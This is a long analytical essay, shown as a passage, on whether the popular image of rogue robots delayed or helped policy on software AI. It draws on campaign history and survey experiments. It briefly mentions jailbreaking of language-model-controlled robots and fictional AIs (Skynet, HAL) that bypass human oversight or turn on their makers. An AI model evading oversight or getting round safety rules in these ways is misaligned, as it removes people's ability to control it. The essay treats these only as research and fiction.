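# How the picture of rogue robots shaped policy on AI without a body

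## Robots, software and the claim to be tested

For about a century, popular fiction has tended to portray dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) as a robot. Governments' first sustained international talks on a danger from AI, which opened in Geneva in 2014, were also about machines with bodies. They concerned weapons that could choose and attack targets on their own, which campaigners and journalists called killer robots. Much of the AI that worries governments today is software that recommends targets to officers, writes computer code and carries out tasks over the internet. On one account of the past two decades, the image of the robot led policymakers to focus on machines and put off dealing with software. The argument over robots may instead have helped governments start work on software sooner, or it may have made little difference.

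### Embodied and disembodied AI

Embodied AI senses and acts through its own physical machine, such as a delivery robot that steers itself along a pavement. Disembodied AI, such as a chatbot, runs only as software and affects the world through data, networks and people. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction and argues that it matters to lawmakers because a machine with a body can hit or cut someone directly, while a virtual system causes physical harm only indirectly. For example, a chatbot's bad medical advice can injure someone only if a person follows it.

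Three kinds of disembodied system matter most here. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, cite accounts attributed to Israeli soldiers that software scored people in the Gaza Strip from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. A software agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers, code and accounts. An agent asked to find a cheaper supplier would search the web, compare prices, write the emails and place the order. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks, from translating a contract to correcting a computer program.

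These kinds overlap. Most current software agents run on a general-purpose model, and engineers now put such models into robots as well. Perlo and colleagues report that robots built this way inherit language models' vulnerability to "jailbreaking", in which a user words a request to get around the safety rules. A rule about models therefore applies to some robots too.

### Three meanings of "rogue robot"

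The phrase "rogue robot" conflates a picture, a class of weapons and a fear. The picture is of a humanoid machine, usually metal and menacing. The weapons, which diplomats call autonomous weapon systems, select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The fear is that a machine will turn on its makers.

A humanoid body, an autonomous weapon and a machine's rebellion can each occur without the other two. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that has pressed for a treaty since 2013, chose a friendly, harmless robot named David Wreckham as its mascot, as Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) recounts. It has a robot body but is not a weapon and does not rebel. An armed quadcopter that searches for people who match a description, and kills them as its owner intended, is an autonomous weapon, but it does not look like a person or rebel. HAL 9000,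 the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), turns on its crew, but it has no humanoid body and was not built as a weapon.

The picture of rogue robots is much older than the weapons. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.*, which he published in 1920 and which opened in January 1921. His artificial workers revolt and wipe out humanity, and by 1923 the play had been translated into thirty languages. Isaac Asimov, who coined the word "robotics" in 1941, instead gave his robots rules, the Three Laws of Robotics, to keep them safe and obedient. The laws come from a 1942 story, and many of his plots are about what happens when a robot follows them in a way nobody foresaw. James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) returned to the revolt and gave the robots weapons. The Conversation's *Lethal autonomous robots must be stopped in their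 tracks* describes the film's opening, in which people run for cover in ruined buildings while hunter-killer robots circle overhead. The film combines the rogue robot, the weapon and the fear, which helps to explain why headline writers find it so useful. But the system controlling its robots, Skynet, is software. *Authoritarian Recursions* (2025) describes Skynet as a system that learns from threats and eventually bypasses human oversight.

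In *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found great variety in how American film and television treat robots, killing and military ethics. She thought the interesting question was why the story of a robot uprising had become so prominent in politics when Hollywood offered so many alternatives.

Most campaigners against autonomous weapons feared machines that work as built, rather than an uprising. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, argued that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because that takes an understanding of human intentions. It also argued that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. Another of its concerns was that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, while a dictator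 with robot troops would no longer have to fear that they might turn on him, which is nearly the reverse of the film plot.

Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, told Carpenter that "we're not talking about the Terminator". Intagliata's *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?* reports that Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, used almost the same words at a scientific meeting. The weapons he had in mind were "much simpler technologies". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). His main concern was that a small killing drone might one day cost as little as a landmine, about £6, and that a handful of people could then launch tens of thousands of them.

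Some campaigners did use the picture of rogue robots. Amnesty International's *Stopping the killer robots before its too late* (2014) opens with "Terminator-like automatons" that kill civilians in a distant war, but these machines are following orders, however badly, to root out enemy fighters. The boundary between obedience and revolt is not always sharp. The campaign objects to weapons that change their own behaviour after release, since nobody can properly control them, and people can lose control of a machine that has no malice. Russell told the Lords that people were right to fear losing control of AI in general, because it is hard to keep power for ever over something more powerful than oneself. He held that view alongside his argument about cheap drones, but he did not base the case for a ban on the fear of losing control.

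### The claim as a chain

The claim that the robot picture steered policy is a claim about causes, with several links:

1. Fiction fixed a picture of dangerous AI as a machine with a body.
2. The picture made the public worry about such machines.
3. Campaigners built on that worry, or at least on the vocabulary that came with it.
4. The campaign took the problem to a forum for weapons, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).
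5. Diplomats in a weapons forum set about defining a weapon.
6. The definition left out software that only advises, persuades or acts online, and governments were slow to deal with it elsewhere.

Bareis and Bächle come closest to making this argument. They hold that the public often thinks of autonomous weapons only as vehicles, missiles and drones, and so underrates attacks carried out through computers and networks. They add that states, armed forces and industry promote this view, which makes it harder to attribute to Hollywood alone. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) makes a more general version of the argument, using Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for visions of technology and its future that shape what institutions work on, fund and regulate.

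Carpenter observed in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) that scholars of international relations often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data. To gather such data, she interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events.

Several links in the claim could fail. For example, the public may have worried first and taken up the image of the rogue robot afterwards. In 2013 Carpenter suspected that the uprising story was popular because of a general unease about the ethics of autonomous killing. If she was right, the worry made the image popular, and removing the image would have changed little.

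There is also a practical explanation for why a weapons forum would arrive at a definition built around hardware. Russell told the Lords that trying to contain the spread of software was "probably futile" and that a ban would apply to the physical weapon. Inspectors have some chance of finding a factory that makes drones by the million, but almost no chance of stopping people from copying code. On that reasoning, a treaty would concentrate on hardware even if films about robots had not influenced its negotiators.

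The campaign's definition clearly leaves out software. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* describes an autonomous weapon as one that detects a target and applies force to it on the basis of sensor readings, without direct human approval. The campaign describes Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems and the US military's Project Maven as data-processing systems that recommend targets. It says they "are not weapons", so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover them. It still discusses their dangers at some length, including officers who trust the computer too much and commanders who use it to avoid responsibility. It says it keeps the definition narrow partly because clear distinctions make it easier to lobby for a treaty. These campaigners had plainly noticed the software, so the claim depends on whether anyone else took up the issue, and how soon.

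In 2012, *Losing Humanity* had drawn the boundary a little differently, counting a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human supervisor if the supervision was too limited to make a real difference. By the same reasoning, some decision-support systems would come close to the campaign's original concern if an officer approved the computer's list of targets without checking it. People could therefore focus on killer robots without having to ignore software.

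### What would count as delay, help or no effect

Policy attention means the time, mandates, staff and rules that governments and international bodies give to a problem. The picture of rogue robots caused delay if software received less of this attention, or received it later, than it would have otherwise. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, years before there were rules for general-purpose models, but that doesn't establish delay, because no such models were on the market in 2014. Better evidence would be a record of officials who put off a proposal on software because robots were already taking up the agenda, or who dismissed it as science fiction. Russell gave roughly this kind of evidence when he said that newspaper pictures of Terminators had made people think autonomous weapons were far off. But he was speaking of weapons with bodies, and further argument is needed to show that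 people dismissed concerns about software for the same reason.

For robots to have delayed policy on software, the attention they received must also have been attention that could have gone to software. The diplomats who discuss killer robots in Geneva are arms-control specialists, and without the robots they would probably have spent those weeks on mines or incendiary weapons, not chatbots. The case that robots caused a delay is stronger for people who could have chosen software instead, such as journalists, research funders and the few officials in each capital who handled all kinds of AI.

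The picture of rogue robots helped if software got attention sooner, or got better rules, because people had already argued about robots. Possible evidence includes officials and campaigners who moved from the weapons talks to wider AI policy and took ideas with them. The most obvious such idea is "meaningful human control", the principle that humans must keep real, informed control over the use of force. A similar phrase in a later law on software is weak evidence, because lawmakers could have found the idea elsewhere. European data-protection law, for example, was already restricting fully automated decisions about people in 1995. To credit the robot debate, one would need to show that the drafters took the idea from it and would not otherwise have had it in time.

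The picture of rogue robots had no effect if policy on software would have moved when it did anyway, for instance because governments respond to products that voters already use. In that case, countries and institutions that took little part in the robot debate should have acted at about the same time as those that were heavily involved. Failing to find evidence of influence is not enough to show that there was none, because the picture may have kept some policies from being proposed, which would leave no record.

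No one can rerun the period without *The Terminator*, so all three answers depend on imperfect comparisons between countries, between forums, or between military and civilian policy. The answers need not agree, because the picture could have held back public understanding while helping a small group of diplomats to think.

Perlo and colleagues reviewed policy on embodied AI in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, mainly on civilian uses, and judged existing rules insufficient. Apart from the UN's discussion of autonomous weapons, they saw an "alarming policy vacuum" on safety. This finding fits poorly with the strongest form of the claim, because if images of robots had drawn lawmakers towards machines with bodies, there should be many rules for such machines. Whatever attention the picture attracted seems to have gone to autonomous weapons, and to have produced more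 discussion than law.

### Timeline, 2004 to 2026

- **January 2004:** Roboticists and philosophers hold the first international symposium on "roboethics" in Sanremo, Italy.
- **2009:** Scientists and philosophers form the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.
- **November 2012:** Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic publish *Losing Humanity*.
- **April 2013:** Non-governmental organisations launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.
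- **November 2013:** The 117 states parties to the CCW agree to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records.
- **May 2014:** The experts' meeting takes place in Geneva.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- **November 2023:** States at the UN General Assembly vote for the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons.
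- **21 November 2026:** The CCW's Seventh Review Conference gives its expert group two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and leaves open whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

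## What robot pictures and the words "killer robots" do to public opinion

If the robot picture shaped policy through public opinion, people who see it or read the words "killer robots" should hold different opinions from people who do not. Researchers can test this by giving randomly chosen groups different words or images, asking everyone the same questions and comparing the answers. Such experiments study framing, which means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and suggest a cause and a remedy.

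In a December 2018 Ipsos poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of people surveyed in 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 22% supported them (Human Rights Watch, 2019). But a poll cannot separate dislike of the weapons from dislike of something people have seen in films.

### The label

Carpenter (2013) surveyed 1,000 Americans shortly after the campaign began. About 55% opposed autonomous weapons, and nearly 40% strongly opposed them. Military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. People with military experience seem less likely than most to base their idea of a weapon on films.

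Carpenter also varied the wording. Half the sample read a question about weapons in dry military language, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". A second question asked half the sample about a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons and the other half about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The answers hardly changed. With 500 people reading each version, she could have missed a shift of up to about six percentage points, but she would have detected the large effect alleged by critics who accused the campaign of scaremongering. Some people had worried that a comic-book name would make the issue look silly, but she found no sign of that either.

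She and Kevin Young, a colleague at Massachusetts, surveyed about 1,000 Americans on the same question and published the results in 2018. As they explained in an article for Good Authority, they again varied the label. They also showed people a list of hit films and television series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards, so the list reminded the first half of science fiction before they answered those questions.

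Neither the label nor the reminder changed opinion in the sample as a whole. Only the most devoted science-fiction viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and they were more opposed still if the reminder came first. Their general opposition is weak evidence that science fiction changes opinion, because people choose what they watch and fans may differ from others in many ways. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the order. But it appeared in only a small part of one sample, and other surveys have linked science-fiction viewing to greater support for AI.

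Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Few mentioned science fiction. People do not always know where their fears come from, so their answers are weak evidence that films had no influence. But the answers fit with a later Ipsos poll, in which 66% of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line and 42% worried about technical malfunctions.

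The article replied to Ed Finn, a scholar of science and the imagination at Arizona State University, who had argued in the *New York Times* that people worry too much about rogue machines. He called this way of thinking about AI dangerous because "the stories we tell influence the decisions we make" about how it should work. Young and Carpenter's results count against one version of his argument, in which films frighten the general public into opposing a weapon. His point about decisions is broader and could apply to engineers and officials, whom they did not survey, and to kinds of AI they did not ask about.

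### How firm the opposition is

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that Carpenter's figures made opposition look more settled than it was. In a 2016 article he asked a version of her question and got a similar result, with 48% opposed and 38% in favour. He told other groups, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose in these groups, and he concluded that opposition was "contextual".

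The disagreement mattered because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. *Losing Humanity* had relied on it in arguing for a ban. Horowitz said it was too early to claim that the weapons violated it. Carpenter replied that he had measured something else, because he had asked people to think only about military advantage and left out the risks, such as dead civilians or a machine going haywire. She compared this to asking about torture after telling people that a bomb is about to go off. She preferred to ask a plain question and let people give their reasons in their own words.

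Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed, and he wanted to see whether anything would change their minds. He thought plain questions had problems too, because most people know little about autonomous weapons and may make up an opinion on the spot, and because someone who objects to all weapons will also object to these.

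Carpenter is more convincing about conscience, since people can find a weapon useful and still think it wrong. Horowitz is more convincing about how opinion might change in a real political debate, where supporters of the weapons would talk about saving soldiers. In both sets of results, people changed their answers when they learned something about what the weapon would do, but hardly at all when a researcher called it a killer robot.

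### Pictures of robots

A picture might change opinions about AI even though a label cannot. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of pictures on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group saw no picture with it. A second saw two voice assistants, represented by an Amazon Echo Dot and Apple's Siri logo. A third saw two real personal robots with some human features, and a fourth saw two film villains, a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron from the *Avengers* series.

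The researchers combined these four conditions with four texts. Some people read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some read that it could "spell the end of humanity", some read both statements and some read neither. That made sixteen groups of about 120 people each. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether. The researchers turned the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 2 was neutral and higher scores meant more support for AI.

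The pictures by themselves made no reliable difference, since chance would produce differences at least as large about a quarter of the time. The statements had a small effect. People who read the hopeful statement averaged 2.59, and those who read the alarming one averaged 2.41. Neither group differed reliably from people who read no statement, who averaged 2.50.

Pictures and texts did have a small effect in combination. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful text and saw pictures of the voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the alarming text and saw pictures of the film villains. The gap is 0.48 points, or 12% of the scale.

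The gap can't be credited to the Terminator alone, because the two groups had also read different texts. The texts account for about 0.18 points of the gap on average, which leaves about 0.30 for the pictures, the way they combined with the texts, and chance. These were the highest and lowest of sixteen groups, and the top and bottom of sixteen groups this size would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if no text or picture had any effect. The combined effect was statistically significant, so it was probably not all chance, but it explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers. The people who got the bleakest combination were still slightly supportive.

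Bingaman and colleagues also came close to testing the difference between disembodied and embodied AI, by comparing pictures of voice assistants with pictures of robots. The choice of picture did not reliably change how much people supported AI. But they did not ask which kind of AI people had in mind afterwards, or which kind they wanted governments to control. The claim that the robot picture steered policy depends more on those two questions than on whether people support AI in general.

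The researchers chose film villains because earlier analyses had found that media coverage of AI often relies on menacing characters from films and television. Young and Carpenter noted that news articles on the prospects for a UN weapons treaty also carried pictures of Terminators. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter attributed most of the science-fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers rather than to the campaign's organisations. So readers see these pictures often, even though a single viewing seems to change little.

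### Who makes the decision to kill

If the label and the picture change opinion so little, something else must explain why people dislike the weapons. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion*, looked for that explanation in an experiment with 999 American adults in June 2022. The participants read about a UN-backed force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and can send either a drone controlled remotely by a human pilot or one controlled by a computer program that chooses the target. The participants had to say which drone they preferred.

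When the researchers gave no information about accuracy, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. People objected to the computer making the decision. The machine's body cannot explain the 7% figure, because both options were drones.

Other groups read figures on how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. When the two were equally accurate, about 13% preferred the autonomous one, judging by the reported odds. When the autonomous drone made slightly fewer mistakes, the share rose to about 60%. A larger advantage did not reliably raise it further. Many people therefore seem to object to autonomous drones because they expect them to make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans estimated the risk of hitting the wrong people at an average of about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

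Some people opposed the autonomous drone for reasons other than risk. Even people who thought the two drones equally risky tended to prefer the piloted one, and some wrote that only a human should take a human life. In another sample of 1,037 people, 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to do it. Most people thought it would be harder to hold anyone accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but assuring participants that officers would answer for unlawful killings did not make them more willing to use it.

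Films may still have some influence. Rosendorf and colleagues suggest that stories of a robot apocalypse may strengthen the belief that autonomous machines are unreliable. They did not test this, and people have other reasons to distrust software, such as their own experience with it. If films are responsible, their influence is fairly easy to undo, since one sentence about error rates changed many people's minds.

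### Six military uses of AI

These weapons experiments cover only machines that can kill, so they can't show whether the worry extends to software. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers software too. Between January and March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, who rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), with 4 as the midpoint. The table gives the average ratings in four of the countries and the unweighted average of all nine national figures.

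| Military use of AI | UK | US | Germany | China | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
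| Suggesting options for attack during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

The last use, an autonomous weapon, got the lowest rating in every country. The other five were rated fairly close together. The drones that disrupt communications, which have a body, were rated almost the same as the software that picks out targets for air strikes. The comparison is imperfect because the software contributes to killing and those drones do not, but it gives no sign that people dislike military AI more when it has a body.

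Jungherr and colleagues also measured opposition on principle by asking people whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms and whether using them is morally unacceptable. If the idea of the killer robot shaped how people saw military AI in general, those who agreed most strongly with these statements should have given all of it low ratings.

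Opposition to killer robots was only weakly related to how people rated the six uses of AI. After allowing for other attitudes, people whose opposition was stronger by one standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the average, rated the six uses together only 0.02 points lower, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For the autonomous weapon alone, the difference was 0.17 points. General attitudes to AI mattered far more. A similar difference in how beneficial people thought AI was for society went with a rating 0.63 points higher.

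The opposition barely carries over to decision-support systems, partly because the principle that a human must control decisions about life and death does not forbid them. When software recommends a target, a human formally makes the decision. On average, Americans rated the statement about human control 6.05 out of 7 and software that identifies targets for air strikes 4.85. Someone can consistently hold both views, though this depends on how carefully the human checks the recommendation. Another reason may be that nearly everyone agrees with the principle, so agreement barely distinguishes people who accept military AI from people who reject it.

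The survey may have made support look higher than it is. Its question about the autonomous weapon described it as a defence system and its victims as enemy units, which probably made it sound more acceptable. Americans in the survey leaned towards calling autonomous weapons morally unacceptable, yet their average rating for this one was slightly above the midpoint. The share of people who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and those who opposed autonomous weapons on principle were more likely to be in this group.

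The results fit the claim that worry about killer robots did not extend to military software, but they do not show that the picture of rogue robots was the reason. People may accept targeting software because they trust the officer who uses it or because they think AI is useful, and they might accept it just as readily if there were no films about robots. People who saw greater risks in AI, including a threat to humanity's existence, were slightly more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their own country needs a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it.

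### Whether one fear crowds out another

The robot picture could also do harm by taking up attention, even if it doesn't change what anyone thinks of robots. None of these experiments measured that effect for robots. The closest well-tested case is the fear that AI will wipe out humanity, which critics often say distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

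In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments they ran in the United States and Britain in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated various outcomes, for instance on how likely and how serious they were.

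The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still thought more likely. In the first experiment, they increased the belief that AI could cause present harms. The best evidence that they distracted people from those harms came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

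Extinction stories may also be less gripping than their critics assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They found that concern rose more when the message was about nearby harms such as lost jobs, and they argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

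Individuals can worry about two things at once. In Hoes and Gilardi's main measures, people rated each risk separately, so a higher score for one did not require a lower score for another. Institutions have less room to do this, because a parliamentary committee has a limited number of sittings and a research funder that pays for one project has less money for the next. A story could therefore change what a ministry works on without changing any voter's opinions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but leave open whether such stories shift institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

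The limited evidence on institutions does not support the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the claim premise by premise and judges it largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown while talk of extinction has increased. Attention to present harms may still have grown faster without that talk. *WHO and artificial intelligence* draws on earlier research that found policy documents mixing "strong" stories about human-like or superintelligent machines with "weak" ones about particular applications. Officials can fit both into one document, but that does not show which got the staff and money.

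Experts tend to worry more about distraction than these findings justify. Those interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained, much as Finn did, that popular stories keep the public from understanding what AI can do now. They may be right about public understanding, which Hoes and Gilardi did not test, since someone can worry about biased software and still imagine it as a robot.

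### Decades of films, and the officials who watched them

An experiment of this kind compares people who have just seen a picture of the Terminator with people who have not just seen one, rather than with people who have never seen one. *The Terminator* was 35 years old when Bingaman and colleagues ran their experiment, so most of the people who were shown no picture had presumably met the character or its imitators many times. The experiment would give the same result whether decades of films had already shaped their opinions or had never influenced them, because one more image would add little in either case.

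Bingaman and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their participants saw each message once and briefly, and call for research on repeated exposure. Comparing countries might help, since people in different places grow up with different stories. Jungherr and colleagues found that only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between the nine countries, while the rest was between people in the same country. National differences in film culture are therefore unlikely to have had a large effect. But Hollywood's robots are well known in all nine countries, so the comparison can't show what opinion would be like without them.

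None of these researchers set out to survey the people who write policy. A few hundred diplomats, officers and civil servants did most of the policy work on autonomous weapons, many of them for years, and the film may have mattered more among them than among the public. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, as saying he was "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate". He wondered whether people would fear the weapons at all if James Cameron had not made the films. Carpenter wrote that science-fiction jokes among specialists ease the tension in an argument and let people who disagree about serious matters laugh together, an influence that a survey of the public would not detect.

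## How campaigners came to speak of killer robots

The campaign against killer robots began with machines that the US military was already using in Iraq. In August 2007 Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wrote in the Guardian about the first armed robots on the battlefield there. The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007) reprints his warning that people were "sleepwalking" into a world where robots decide whom to kill. He thought the machines that would decide were "not bright enough to be called stupid". He called for international legislation and a code of ethics for autonomous robots.

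*The grim reality of robots at war* (Sharkey, 2008) put the number of robots in use in Iraq at more than 4,000, most of which dealt with bombs and carried no guns. Human operators controlled them remotely, so Sharkey was warning about a later step, robots without operators, but he could cite military robots already in use. *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012) placed military robots in a long line of weapons, from stones and bows to cannon and aerial bombing, that let people kill from further and further away.

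Scientific American reported Sharkey's proposal for a global ban on autonomous weapons until they could comply with the laws of war. His main technical objection was to the software. At the time, computers could not reliably pick out a cow in a picture of a farmyard, and he doubted that a robot could tell friend from foe in the smoke of a battle. A program that only recommended targets would be dangerous for the same reason, but an armed robot was easier to picture, and the US military had just sent some to war.

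Sharkey was a judge on the BBC's *Robot Wars*, a television contest between home-made machines, and he knew how to get into the newspapers. Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) noted that he had titled one article "March of the killer robots", so the phrase was in use years before the campaign began. Some of the coverage was disrespectful. The Register's *AI prof* (2008) reported a "robopocalypse warning" from him and told readers to flee from the "ATTACK OF THE ROBOT TERRORISTS".

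The argument behind the joke was that parts were getting cheap enough for amateurs to build autonomous weapons. Sharkey made it in a speech to the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, Times Higher Education reported. Russell developed the same point in his evidence to the House of Lords about drones that cost as little as landmines. Sharkey also complained that it was the military who had taken their ideas about AI from science fiction.

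### From a committee of academics to a coalition

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small group of academics that Sharkey helped to found in 2009, spent 2010 to 2013 raising awareness among experts, according to Rosert and Sauer's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020). Politicians began to take notice only after Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012. Rosert and Sauer call Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross "gatekeepers" of humanitarian arms control because other organisations and governments tend to take up concerns about a weapon once these two have, and to ignore them otherwise.

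Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic gave *Losing Humanity* the subtitle "The Case Against Killer Robots". A few weeks later, Sharkey (2012) explained in the Guardian column *America's mindless killer robots must be stopped* that the report was not about "Terminator-style cyborgs" and that there was "not even a whiff of Skynet". Over the next decade, campaigners also used the name while disowning the picture of rogue robots that came with it.

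Non-governmental organisations formed the coalition in October 2012 and launched it publicly in April 2013. Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) shows Sharkey at the launch beside Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. Others in the coalition had a similar background. Hunt, for example, was at Mines Action Canada when she wrote *Campaigner's Kit* (2019), a handbook for activists on how to build a national campaign and use social media.

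*When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) quotes the coalition's original demand for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. In an article for Human Rights Watch five years after the launch, Wareham still described her work as an effort to ban these weapons pre-emptively.

The subject reached the UN in summer 2013 through Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. In a report to the Human Rights Council, he asked all states to stop testing, producing, acquiring and using "lethal autonomous robots", at least for now. He thought letting such machines kill people might "denigrate the value of life itself". His job was to investigate unlawful killing by any means, in peace or war, but he too wrote about robots. Governments then took the matter to the CCW, a forum that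 deals only with weapons.

### Researchers and their film

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They thought such weapons would be ideal for assassinations and for killing people of a particular ethnic group. By the time Solovyeva and Hynek wrote about the letter, 4,502 researchers had signed it.

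These people built software, so they were well placed to warn about software in general, but they also had a reason to focus on one kind of weapon. They wrote that most AI researchers did not want others to tarnish the field by making weapons, because a public backlash could deprive society of the benefits of AI. Banning autonomous weapons would protect the reputation of the rest of AI. Solovyeva and Hynek criticise the letter and later statements for equating a military AI race with a race for autonomous weapons, since armed forces also use AI for surveillance, planning and many other purposes.

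Company founders followed in 2017. In *'Killer robots' will be nothing like the movies show*, Walsh (2022) recalls organising a letter to the UN from Elon Musk and more than 100 other heads of AI and robotics companies, which received more votes than the Pope for a disarmament award. A pledge the next year, eventually signed by 247 organisations and 3,253 individuals, committed signatories not to take part in or support the making, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

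This side of the debate's best-known picture is *Slaughterbots*, a short film from November 2017. Rosert and Sauer describe the Future of Life Institute as the driving force behind it and Russell as its expert adviser. The film begins as a sales presentation for a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the person's skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians of one party and students who had shared a political video online.

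*Slaughterbots* replaced the red-eyed metal skeleton with drones that an engineer could imagine building. Software also plays a large part in the story, because the attackers find the students they target through social media and the drones identify them by their faces. A government could use the same list of names to arrest the students or deny them jobs, without any drones. But the film was made to promote a weapons treaty, and it ends with drones flying into a lecture hall.

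### What science fiction did for the campaigners

From her interviews and observation for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter concluded that science fiction made conversation easier between policy communities that were often hostile to one another, such as military lawyers and disarmament activists. It also meant that campaigners had to spend time dealing with an image that most of them had not chosen. She did not conclude that science fiction had caused the campaign.

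Campaigners could hardly avoid science fiction. At the Geneva meeting in May 2014, Carpenter photographed science-fiction imagery inside the UN, and Good Authority printed the picture with her article. Some campaigners used films when it suited them. Wareham responded to the remake of *RoboCop* in February 2014 with a post on the campaign's website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Shortly before the Geneva meeting, she published another article, titled "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

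Interviews and observation are better for learning how activists handle a film than whether it influenced them. Campaigners whom critics accuse of scaremongering have a reason to play down Hollywood's influence. The order of events, however, supports Carpenter. *The Terminator* had been out for 23 years when Sharkey wrote his first warning in 2007, and the new development that year was the use of armed robots in Iraq. The issue became political only five years later, when a large human rights organisation had adopted it.

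Fiction therefore played a smaller role in the choice of name. Sharkey could have called the machines something else, but "robot" was the ordinary word for what he had seen in the reports from Iraq. Still, decades of fiction had already made "killer robots" familiar to the public.

### The case for a simple name

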